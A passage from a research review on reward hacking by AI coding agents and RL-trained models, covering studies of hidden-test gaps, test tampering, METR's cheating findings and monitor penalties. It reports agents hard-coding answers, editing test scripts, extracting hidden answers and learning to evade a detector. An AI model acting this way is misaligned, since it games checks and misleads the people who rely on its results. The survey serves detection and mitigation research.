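Reviews after 15% of steps appeared to help with kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not, and there is no obvious reason for the difference. The drop of 17 points is larger than the variation that the study reports for each model's baseline, but the pattern gives little reason to expect the same result on other tasks. Reviewing every new best score had the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench, although the increase of about 21 points on ALE-Bench is equivalent to only two of its ten problems. The search keeps selecting the highest visible score, so it rewards a model for keeping an exploit even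 if the model has identified it as one.

### From kernels to whole programs

SpecBench shares a preprint entry with the earlier study, but it is a new experiment with different tasks and a different measure. Its 30 tasks ask agents to build complete programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both in the same query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

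gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

This removes the timing noise, since the tests check only whether a program works. A reference program passes both sets of tests for every task, so the tests are at least consistent with each other.

Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several other models. Nearly all runs ended with almost perfect visible scores, but the hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on the search method. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor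 predictor of the gap in any single run.

In the most blatant hack, Codex wrote a C compiler that looked up answers instead of compiling. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because its visible score was higher.

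Such exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking, although it adds 65 points to what they call the "reward hacking gap".

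The repair test from the first section distinguishes the two cases. Replacing the table of answers with the real compiler would lower the visible score from 97% to 53%, so the table is a hack. Making the database's features work together would not lower its score, so the database has an ordinary bug that the visible tests missed.

The same test raises doubts about another of the paper's examples, Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and without using SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The test suite used in its development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but rejecting invalid programs would not have lowered the compiler's score on that suite.

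Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when an agent can write the right program but lacks the feedback to find it. The new version also makes a weaker claim about long searches. More steps did not reliably close the gap and widened it in several settings, but with one search method the typical gap stayed fairly flat.

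### Reading the programs as well as scoring them

Reading the programs that fail a hidden test is a more direct way to find out what the test detects. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) did this in *EVILGENIE* with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder with the problem, a template for the solution, the visible tests and the script that ran them. It could edit all of these files, so it could hard-code the answers or change the tests. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. They also used language models as judges, looked for edits to the test files, and read every flagged program themselves.

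The tests for nine problems were unfair because they either accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Gabor and colleagues reported these "ambiguous" problems separately.

| Agent | Hard-coded answers or changed tests, 145 fair problems | Heuristic solutions, 145 fair problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 |
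| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 0% | 2 |

A heuristic solution follows some method but does not solve the problem in general. For example, one program by Claude Code solved small cases properly and printed 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues call such solutions misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since they may be an honest best effort. If heuristic solutions counted as reward hacking, Claude Code's rate on the fair problems would rise from about 2% to about 23%.

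Across all 154 problems and the three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics, three were correct but too slow, and one missed an unusual case. So half of the programs that the held-out rule would count as hacks were not hacks.

The rule also missed seven of the 14 submissions that Gabor and colleagues classified as reward hacking. Three of the seven failed even the visible tests, and four passed every test. One of the four came from Gemini, which had written a correct program but changed the test script. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code also passed all the tests on fair problems, because the hidden cases had the same weaknesses as the visible ones.

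These rates are much lower than those in Weco AI's first study, partly because Gabor and colleagues looked for particular behaviour, while the Weco researchers counted every visible gain that did not carry over. The tasks also differ. A contest program cannot score higher once it passes its tests, but a kernel can always score higher by running faster, so shortcuts can keep raising its score. Gabor and colleagues tested agents from 2025, and the rates may not apply to newer ones.

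### Why hacking fell in agents that rewrote themselves

A result that Weco AI published in September 2026 seems to point the other way. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code around a language model without changing the model itself. This code selects which candidates to revise and what to put in each prompt. In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. It accepted a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions scored higher on data that the agent had never seen.

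Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on kernels, which had played no part in the selection. For each of 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, they compared the kernel's speedup on its own with its speedup in training. The original agent hacked on 55% of the combinations, the step-47 agent on 39%, and the final agent, from step 85, on 32%. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years hacked on 39%.

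This result is consistent with the earlier rise from 26.4% to 57.8%, because that study followed the same agents through longer searches, while this one compared different agents at 20 steps each. The final agent might still hack more after 100 steps than after 20.

One likely reason for the decline is that the selection rule rejected rewrites that raised only the visible scores. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had higher visible scores than the current agent but not higher hidden scores. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system never optimised for less hacking, but selecting agents whose visible gains carried over to hidden data is close to doing so.

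The decline may also come from a sentence in the prompts. Whenever the final agent asks the model for code, it adds that a hidden test will score the result and that robust solutions are preferable. Adding the same sentence to the original agent's prompts would show how much of the decline it explains. Srikanth and colleagues do not attribute the decline to any particular rewrite.

The definition of hacking also changed, so the percentages in the two studies are not comparable. In the new study, a kernel counts as a hack if it is more than 1.02 times as fast on its own but crashes in training or keeps less than half of its speedup there. This definition can penalise very good kernels. If an operation takes 10% of the training time, a kernel that runs it three times as fast speeds up training by only 7%. That kernel would pass the first study's test but fail this one. An agent could also lower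 its hacking rate by finding fewer kernels that pass the 1.02 threshold, because only those can count as hacks.

The samples are also small. The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations, so the final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three combinations. If all 38 were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as the one between the first and last agents about one time in 25. They may not be, because the same kernel can appear in more than one training program.

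### How cheating blurs measurements of ability

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Hiding the tests is not always enough either, because in another task the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

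The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could. Excluding these attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is also far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

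The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a factor of 24 corresponds to about a year and a half of progress. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

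METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A high rate may therefore partly reflect unclear rules, as with Gabor and colleagues' ambiguous problems. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends stating the rules clearly in the prompt and closing loopholes in the tasks. It also advises evaluators to review records of agents' work with the help of AI tools, and to agree on what agents may use in each benchmark. CAISI found cheating in its own past evaluations by searching them with such a tool.

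Guidance on the website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. This definition makes sense for judging whether a score is valid. A user who needs a fast kernel for training gains nothing from one that fails in training, whether the cause was an exploit or an honest mistake. But the same score cannot show how inclined a model is to exploit a test, because honest mistakes also lower it.

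The guidance also warns that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions. In one of its examples, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Until then, a model that had not looked up answers would have seemed worse than its rivals. Rerunning the affected tasks without the loophole, as Scale AI did, also avoids guessing whether a model that cheated could have succeeded honestly.

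## Training experiments with a known loophole

Held-out test results don't separate exploits from ordinary bugs and timing noise. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model on a task with a loophole they already know about. They can then compute the true reward for every answer and see when the model switches from solving the task to gaming it. The last-pair experiment worked this way, but its designers taught the model the shortcut beforehand. Most of the experiments below left the model to find the loophole during training, and several also tested ways to stop the model from exploiting it.

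The simplest loophole is a secret word that earns a reward. The AI company Prime Intellect asked models for short pieces of prose and rewarded them for including an unrelated word such as "silver". Researchers can detect this hack without a judgment call by checking whether the word is in the answer. However, models do not always find a planted loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a first attempt to elicit hacking with reinforcement learning alone failed.

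### An arithmetic game with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. With 3, 5 and 10 and a target of 25, one solution is 3 × 5 + 10. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 if it doesn't. The true reward, which isn't used in training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. The proxy check doesn't detect changes to the problem or the test, so the model can earn the proxy reward without the true one by altering either.

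Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack the reward. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was available throughout training.

The result changed when Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on another model's answers, a common way to prepare for reinforcement learning. They collected 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. o4-mini had sometimes altered the test when it failed to find a solution, and the filter kept those answers because it checked only the test result.

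After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Hacking was spreading within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, it peaked at 80% to 90% of answers during training, while the true reward fell. After training, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96% of its answers when it always wrote its most likely answer, and in 85% with random sampling. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. So the 190 examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the hacking in this model.

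Contamination of 1% is not enough for every model. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked after the same fine-tuning, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues therefore raised the share of hacks to 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 examples for three small models. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% hacking in all three cases, but took longer with 5% hacks. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% hacking with 5% hacks and at about 50% with 10% or 20%.

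They conclude that the proportion of hacks matters, not the size of the dataset. But the total was fixed at 2,000 examples, so the number of hacks rose with the proportion, from 100 to 200 to 400, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Oddly, Qwen2.5-3B hacked more with reinforcement learning alone, about 60% of the time, than it did after fine-tuning on data with 5% hacks. Perhaps the 95% of examples without hacks made it less likely to hack.

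To test whether the hacking transferred to other tasks, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden. A language model judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had been written only to satisfy them. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the share of such programs rose from 4% before any training to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B. On harder LeetCode problems, the final shares were 10% to 14%. The models hacked these problems in a new way, by writing the answers to the visible tests into their programs.

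Two features of this test may make the transfer look larger than it is. The prompts kept the two-file format of the training task and again stated that only passing the test would count. The rate also covers only programs that pass the visible tests, so it rises if training makes a model worse at writing honest programs that pass them.

### When a penalty can turn training around

Khalifa and colleagues then tried to stop Qwen2.5-7B from hacking after the contaminated fine-tuning. Instructions not to touch the test cut hacking quickly but made the model worse at the arithmetic. The stricter wording drove the true reward to zero, and the milder wording left it near 40%. A penalty that reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 worked better. It kept hacking below 20% while the true reward kept rising, and it lowered the rate of hacks on HumanEval from 38% to 15% at best.

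The mild penalty probably works because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, even though a hack's reward of 0.25 is still better than the zero for an honest failure. Suppose a group of eight has two honest solutions worth 1, four hacks worth 0.25 and two failures worth 0. The mean is 0.375, so the hacks fall below it and training makes them less likely. In a group with four hacks, four failures and no honest solution, the mean is 0.125 and training reinforces the hacks. A mild penalty therefore depends on honest solutions being common, as they are in this game.

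Applying the penalty requires some way to recognise a hack. In Countdown-Code, comparing the returned files with the originals is enough.

### Comparing interventions on LeetCode

Most tasks have no such perfect detector. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) studied the effect of worse ones in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps of GRPO on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The loophole was that a submitted program could replace the checker's test procedure with its own. The prompt named the procedure but did not say that it could be replaced.

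Before training, the model tried to use the loophole in about one of every 1,100 answers. In every run without an intervention, it found the loophole within 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of evaluation answers, and in another 14% they replaced the tests even though their program was correct. Models trained the same way without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

Each intervention used a monitor that flagged suspected hacks. The penalty subtracted an amount equal to the reward for a correct answer from the reward of each flagged answer, while screening left flagged answers out of the training update. One monitor used the true test results. Another was a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The third was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each combination of intervention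 and monitor had three runs.

| Monitor | Result with penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|
| True test results | About 0% hacking; solved more problems than the models trained without the loophole | 0.9% hacking; also solved more problems |
| Probe | 0% hacking | Hacking took over in one run |
| Language-model judge | Limited hacking, but the model learned less | Hacking took over in two runs, and the model learned less |

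Hacks slowly increased in some runs even when screening used perfect information. Wong and colleagues point to answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests. These did not count as hacks, so screening left them in, and training kept reinforcing the replacement of tests. A penalty discourages hacks directly, which may also discourage replacing the tests.

Wong and colleagues flipped some of the perfect monitor's verdicts to see how accurate a monitor must be. At 90% accuracy with a penalty, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. This may be partly because hacking still got a higher reward than failing honestly. If passing adds 1, being flagged subtracts 1, and the monitor is wrong one time in ten, a hack gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average and an honest failure gets −0.1. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet no run that used it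 hacked. They suggest that the probe may detect something that precedes a hack, but with three runs the difference could also be luck.

The judge's errors were mostly false alarms. It caught 85% to 95% of hacks but was right only about half the time overall, so it also punished much legitimate work. Across all monitors, penalties stopped hacking more reliably than screening did. Hacking rose above 20% in four runs with screening and one with a penalty. When the monitors were equally accurate, screening reduced coding ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did.

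Wong and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which openly asks for the hack during training and removes the request afterwards, with the aim that the model learns to hack only when asked. Once the request was gone, models from some runs hacked little and others hacked almost always. The prompt that best prevented hacking also reduced coding ability the most. In Countdown-Code, the same method had almost eliminated hacking at test time. The results may differ because Khalifa and colleagues named the exact loophole in their training prompt, whereas only some of the LeetCode prompts did.

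### Hacking that fades and comes back

A model that rarely hacks early in training may still hack more later. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) adapted the LeetCode setup for two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In all five runs of each model, hacking appeared, faded and returned without any intervention.

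In roughly the first ten steps, many answers replaced the tests with other real tests, which the model's own programs then failed. Hacking earned little reward, and from about step 10 to step 25 the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded because the problems were too hard. Hacking then returned, this time with replacement tests that no program could fail, and dominated the rest of training.

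Wu and Tang suspected that whether a model returned to hacking depended on how scarce honest rewards were. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer problems and did return to it. In a second experiment, they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner in both models when the limit was lower. This is direct evidence for the mechanism in the group of eight above, where hacks become more common when there is no honest solution to outscore them.

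Their remedy also reads the model's activations. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker took an improper shortcut, none of them about programming, and averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs. This gives a "shortcut direction". Each answer gets a score for how far its activations point that way, and z is this score relative to the rest of its group, in standard deviations. If z is above zero, the reward r becomes

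r · (1 − α · σ(z)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Answers with z at or below zero keep their full reward. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty for the rest. Wu and Tang call the change a discount, but at their chosen α of 2, any answer with an above-average score loses its whole reward or more, because σ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1 for positive z, which puts the factor between 0 and −1. With z = 1, a hack's reward drops from 3.5 to −1.6. At α = 1 the same hack would keep 0.9, still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. This fits their finding that Phi-4-mini hacked 84% of the time at α = 1 and 25% at α = 2.

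| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction blocked while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Reward changed by the formula | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Without loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

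The remedy restored most of the lost coding ability but left a good deal of hacking. Because z compares each answer with its own group, some answers fall below the average even when the whole group consists of hacks, and those answers keep their full reward. The method therefore works best while some answers in each group are not hacks.

### Ten runs with and without a penalty

The choice of penalty strength is also central to *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports one comparison with ten random seeds per condition, more than most work in this area. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved basic Python problems. It was shown one test per problem and received a reward of 1 for passing it; the other tests were hidden. A small length penalty made the shortcut slightly more attractive. The penalty was only 0.003 per 100 characters, but if all eight programs in a group pass, their rewards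 differ only by length, and GRPO's standardisation magnifies that difference.

The penalty was based on the score of a self-report probe. After the model finished a program, it was run again with the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes" appended. The probe used the activations at the end of that answer to estimate the probability ψ that the program was a hack. The training reward was the original reward minus 10ψ.

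After 120 training steps, Jiang and colleagues tested each run on 60 new problems. They classified a run as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of the problems, hacking if its pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above its pass rate on all tests, and honest otherwise.

| Result after 120 steps | No penalty | Penalty with weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 runs | 2 runs |
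| Collapsed | 2 runs | 1 run |
| Honest | 1 run | 7 runs |
| Average share of problems with all tests passed | 1.2% | 28.5% |

The only honest run without a penalty passed the visible test on 8% of problems and all tests on none, so it counts as honest only because it rarely passed even the visible test. The seven honest runs with the penalty passed all tests on 23% to 45% of problems. The hacking label is also rough. One of the two penalised runs that count as hacking had a gap of 33 points, just over the limit, but passed all tests on 35% of problems, a higher rate than two of the honest runs achieved. If the penalty made no difference, a split as uneven as one honest run without it and seven with it would arise about one time in 50.

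Jiang and colleagues propose HackTrace, which reads activations that the model produces while it writes code, so it needs no second pass. They trained it on 133,009 attempts at programming-contest problems and labelled every attempted hack as a hack, even if it failed to pass the tests. Many detectors learn only from successful hacks. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained that way often ranked failed hacks as more honest than real solutions.

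They then used both monitors as penalties when training Qwen3-8B on contest problems, with 16 runs per setting. Some of the training problems had a wrong visible test, which the model could pass only by reward hacking. In each pair of figures below, the first is for HackTrace and the second is for the self-report probe.

| Penalty weight | Hacks among programs that pass | Honest passes per attempt |
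|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% / 52.5% | 9.5% / 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% / 38.8% | 23.1% / 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% / 4.4% | 27.4% / 28.5% |

At weight 0.5, HackTrace gave successful hacks an average score of 0.88 and failed programs 0.16. A hack therefore earned a reward of 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 and a failure earned −0.08, so hacking was still the best option whenever the model could not find an honest solution. With these scores, the weight would have to exceed 1/(0.88 − 0.16), or about 1.4, before a hack earned less than a failure.

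A large weight brings a different risk. At weight 10, a suspicion of only 0.1 cancels the whole reward for an honest success. In a version of the experiment where all visible tests were correct, the self-report probe penalized honest passing programs by an average of 1.99, about twice their reward. With longer training, the models under this penalty increasingly stopped submitting programs. By step 360, 90% of attempts on new problems were empty, compared with 21% under HackTrace. An empty file receives zero reward, which was more than the average net reward for an honest success. A probe trained on more complete labels did not cause this decline in submissions.

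Training can also teach a model to evade its monitor. Jiang and colleagues used a word-frequency detector as the penalty. At first it ranked a random hack above a random honest program 96% of the time, but by step 240 this had dropped to 14%. By then 46% of the passing programs in training were hacks, most of them without the comments that the detector relied on. HackTrace, which was not used in that training, still flagged 96% of these hacks. Wong and colleagues saw signs of the same effect on LeetCode, where monitors lost about 16 points of accuracy over the runs that ended in hacking.

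The high hacking rates in these contest experiments are partly due to the instructions. Under the prompt's rules, a program counted as a success if it recognised the example inputs and printed the expected outputs. Without that permission, the untrained model took shortcuts in 0.9% of attempts instead of 22%. A program can also pass honestly and still be incorrect. With strong penalties, only 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, though this was well above the 3% to 6% without a penalty.

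### How far the results apply to discovery systems

These loopholes were easy to find and would be easy to close. Most of them exist because the model can change the test, so keeping the test out of its reach removes them. Widely spaced test points, a timer that stops too early, and similar gaps misled searches for kernels and constructions without any file being altered, so a monitor that looks for tampering would miss them. Nobody in these studies trained a probe to recognise a function that dips below zero between test points.

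The models are also small, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, while TTT-Discover used one with 120 billion. A larger model finds honest solutions more often, which should reduce hacking, but it may also find subtler loopholes. The results from Countdown-Code are mixed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted hacking better than the 3-billion one, but the larger Qwen models generally resisted it less well than the smaller ones.

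The form of the reward probably matters most. In nearly all of these experiments, a hack earns the same reward as a correct solution, so a model that can solve the problems gains little by hacking. This is why Phi-4-mini kept solving easy problems legitimately. In a search for faster kernels or better bounds, an incorrect result that passes the checker can score higher than every correct one, and it keeps that advantage even when many correct results also pass. New records are also rare, and hacking returned when correct solutions were rare.

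A fixed penalty has a related weakness when scores have no upper limit. Suppose an honest kernel earns 1, the reward is proportional to speed, and the penalty for a detected hack is also 1. A hack that appears 1.5 times as fast receives 0.5, less than the honest kernel, but one that appears ten times as fast receives 9. Giving every detected hack a reward of zero avoids this, but it makes the monitor part of the validity check, with its own false accepts and false rejects.

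Planted loopholes could still help detect hacking in a real search. EleutherAI wants to test "canaries", which are easily hackable problems placed in an evaluation set to show when hacking starts. A discovery system could attempt a few such problems, with known best answers, at regular intervals during training. If it began to exploit them, researchers would need to check its recent records more closely. If it didn't, that would not guarantee that the records were valid, because a model can learn to exploit a rounding error in one checker without ever learning to tamper with a test.

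## Experiments on hard gates, partial credit and capped rewards

The penalties in the training experiments lowered the reward for hacks that a monitor had caught. Most candidates that fail a check do so without hacking, for example because a program crashes or a graph has one triangle too many. Designers must also decide whether these candidates should earn any reward.

Researchers in evolutionary computation faced this question long before language models wrote the candidates. Their harshest rule, the death penalty, gives the worst possible fitness to any candidate with a violation. A penalty function, the soft gate of the first section, subtracts an amount for each violation. Feasibility-first ranking places every valid candidate above every invalid one, then ranks valid candidates by score and invalid ones by violation, smallest first.

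The rules can rank the same graph very differently. In the 50-vertex problem, the record graph has 175 edges, and adding any other edge creates one triangle and six four-cycles. The death penalty ranks the resulting 176-edge graph level with a program that crashes, although deleting one edge would restore the record. A penalty of 1 for each forbidden cycle gives it a score of 176 − 7 = 169, above a mediocre valid graph with 160 edges and below the record. A penalty of 0.1 gives it 175.3, so an invalid graph beats the record. Feasibility-first ranking places it below the mediocre graph and above the crash.

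### A hard gate against a deduction for each violation

*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a hard gate with a soft one. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items from a list. Each item has a value, and some pairs add or subtract value when chosen together. A valid set must stay within size limits, include any item that another chosen item requires, contain no pairs that exclude each other, and take at most one item from certain groups. In many problems the pair values far outweigh the item values, so picking the best-looking items one by one gives poor results.

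The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, wrote a complete solver program for each problem, and the program had five seconds to run. Massoudi and colleagues trained the model with GRPO in groups of 64, for 90 steps of four problems each, which makes 23,040 programs. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each model on 1,000 new problems. The reward was

R = 0.1 · format + 0.2 · execution + 0.7 · quality

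where quality is the value of the chosen set, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, or zero if the set breaks any rule.

With this hard gate, 97.8% of the answers were valid. Massoudi and colleagues then changed only the quality term, so that it lost 0.15 for each violation, with a minimum of 0, instead of dropping straight to zero. The share of valid answers fell to 57.4%, and most of the invalid answers left out a required item.

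Even with the hard gate, the execution term gave partial credit. It gave 0.1 for code that ran, 0.1 for output in the right form, up to 0.2 for signs that the code treated the problem as a graph, and 0.3 for a valid set. An invalid set instead lost 0.03 per violation, up to a total of 0.2. The table gives the total reward early in training for programs that have the right format and show signs of treating the problem as a graph.

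| Result | Reward with hard gate | Reward with deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Program crashes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Quality 0.9 before deductions, seven violations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Quality 0.9 before deductions, one violation | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Valid set, quality 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Valid set, quality 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Both designs give invalid programs some credit, with more for fewer violations, but they differ in whether an invalid set can outscore a valid one. With the deduction, the first violation lowers the reward by 0.171 in total, so breaking a rule is worthwhile if it raises the quality by more than about 0.24. For a second violation, the further gain needed is only about 0.16. Where pair values are large, leaving out a required item that clashes with the rest could easily raise the quality that much.

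The soft gate does not seem to have made the model worse at finding valuable sets. Massoudi and colleagues measured how far each answer fell short of the best score found by any compared method, and counted an invalid answer as a 100% shortfall. The average shortfall was 43.5% with the soft gate and 4.1% with the hard gate. If all invalid answers counted in full, they account for 42.6 of the soft gate's 43.5 points, which leaves an average shortfall of about 1.6% on its valid answers. The same calculation gives about 2.0% for the hard gate. Nearly all of the soft-gate model's disadvantage therefore came from breaking rules, although the problems on which it found a valid set may have been the easier ones.

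### How much of the difference is due to the gate

Another experiment in the same paper makes the 40-point difference harder to interpret. Massoudi and colleagues compute a set's quality by dividing its value by a rough estimate of the best possible value. The estimate is the average positive pair value times the number of pairs that fit. In a variant, they instead added up that number of the largest pair values. Suppose the positive pair values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, only three pairs fit, and the items have no value of their own. The variant raises the estimate from 18 to 24, so a set worth 18 gets a quality of 0.75 instead of 1.

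This variant kept the hard gate, but the share of valid answers fell to 57.5% and 55.2% with two seeds and stayed at 98.5% with the third. Changing the scale of the quality score was therefore enough to cause failures as bad as the soft gate's. With three seeds per design, some of the soft gate's poor result may reflect a training recipe that fails easily when anything changes.

The hard gate also did much worse with a simpler execution term. The simpler term gave 1 for a valid set, 0.5 for a program that ran but broke a rule, and 0.1 for output in the wrong form. It left out the original term's deduction for programs that sort the items by value and ignore the pairs, the untrained model's usual shortcut. On average, 74.8% of answers were valid, with a standard deviation of 19.2 percentage points between seeds.

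That deduction applied if the code contained the words "sorted" and "weight" but not "interactions", and the bonus for graph-like code required one word from a list that includes "graph" and "neighbor". A comment with the right word could therefore avoid the deduction or earn the bonus. Massoudi and colleagues cut the bonus to a fifth after 40% of the training, which limits what a model can gain from it. Still, 99.8% of the valid programs used simulated annealing, a method that makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. "Neighbor" is the usual name for a changed solution in that method, so the word list may have helped steer the model towards it.

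Conditions also favoured the hard gate, because valid programs were common from the start. In repeat runs, Massoudi and colleagues counted the valid programs in 1,284 training groups of 64. The average rose from 23 early in training to 51 late in training. About 14% of groups had none, and this share hardly changed. Late in training, the groups with at least one valid program averaged 59, so on most problems nearly every program was valid and on a few none was. The groups with no valid programs still gave some signal, since the execution term distinguishes a crash from one violation and one violation from seven.

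With the same hard-gated design, 99.3% of answers were valid on job-shop scheduling, a standard problem of assigning operations to machines. Massoudi and colleagues report no soft-gate run for that problem.

### Counting violations and measuring them

Deducting a fixed amount per violation penalizes slight and serious violations equally. The item-selection task allows no finer measure, because a required item is either present or missing, but geometric rules do. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch when the shortest distance between their axes is exactly 2. If a change to the program moves the axes from 3 apart to 2.1 apart, the number of touching pairs stays the same, but the squared error in the distance falls from 1 to 0.01. This explains why a score based on distances worked better than a count when Georgiev and colleagues searched for cylinders that all touch one another. They report that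 AlphaEvolve in general does best on smooth scores that it can improve step by step, and sometimes struggles on others.

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a search that stalled on a counting penalty. The task, a version of the Heilbronn problem, is to place 11 points in an equilateral triangle so that the smallest of the 165 triangles they form is as large as possible. A score of 1 matches AlphaEvolve's result. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, revised one program at a time for 512 rounds and kept a new version only if it scored higher than the best so far. The checker gave zero to any arrangement with a point outside the triangle.

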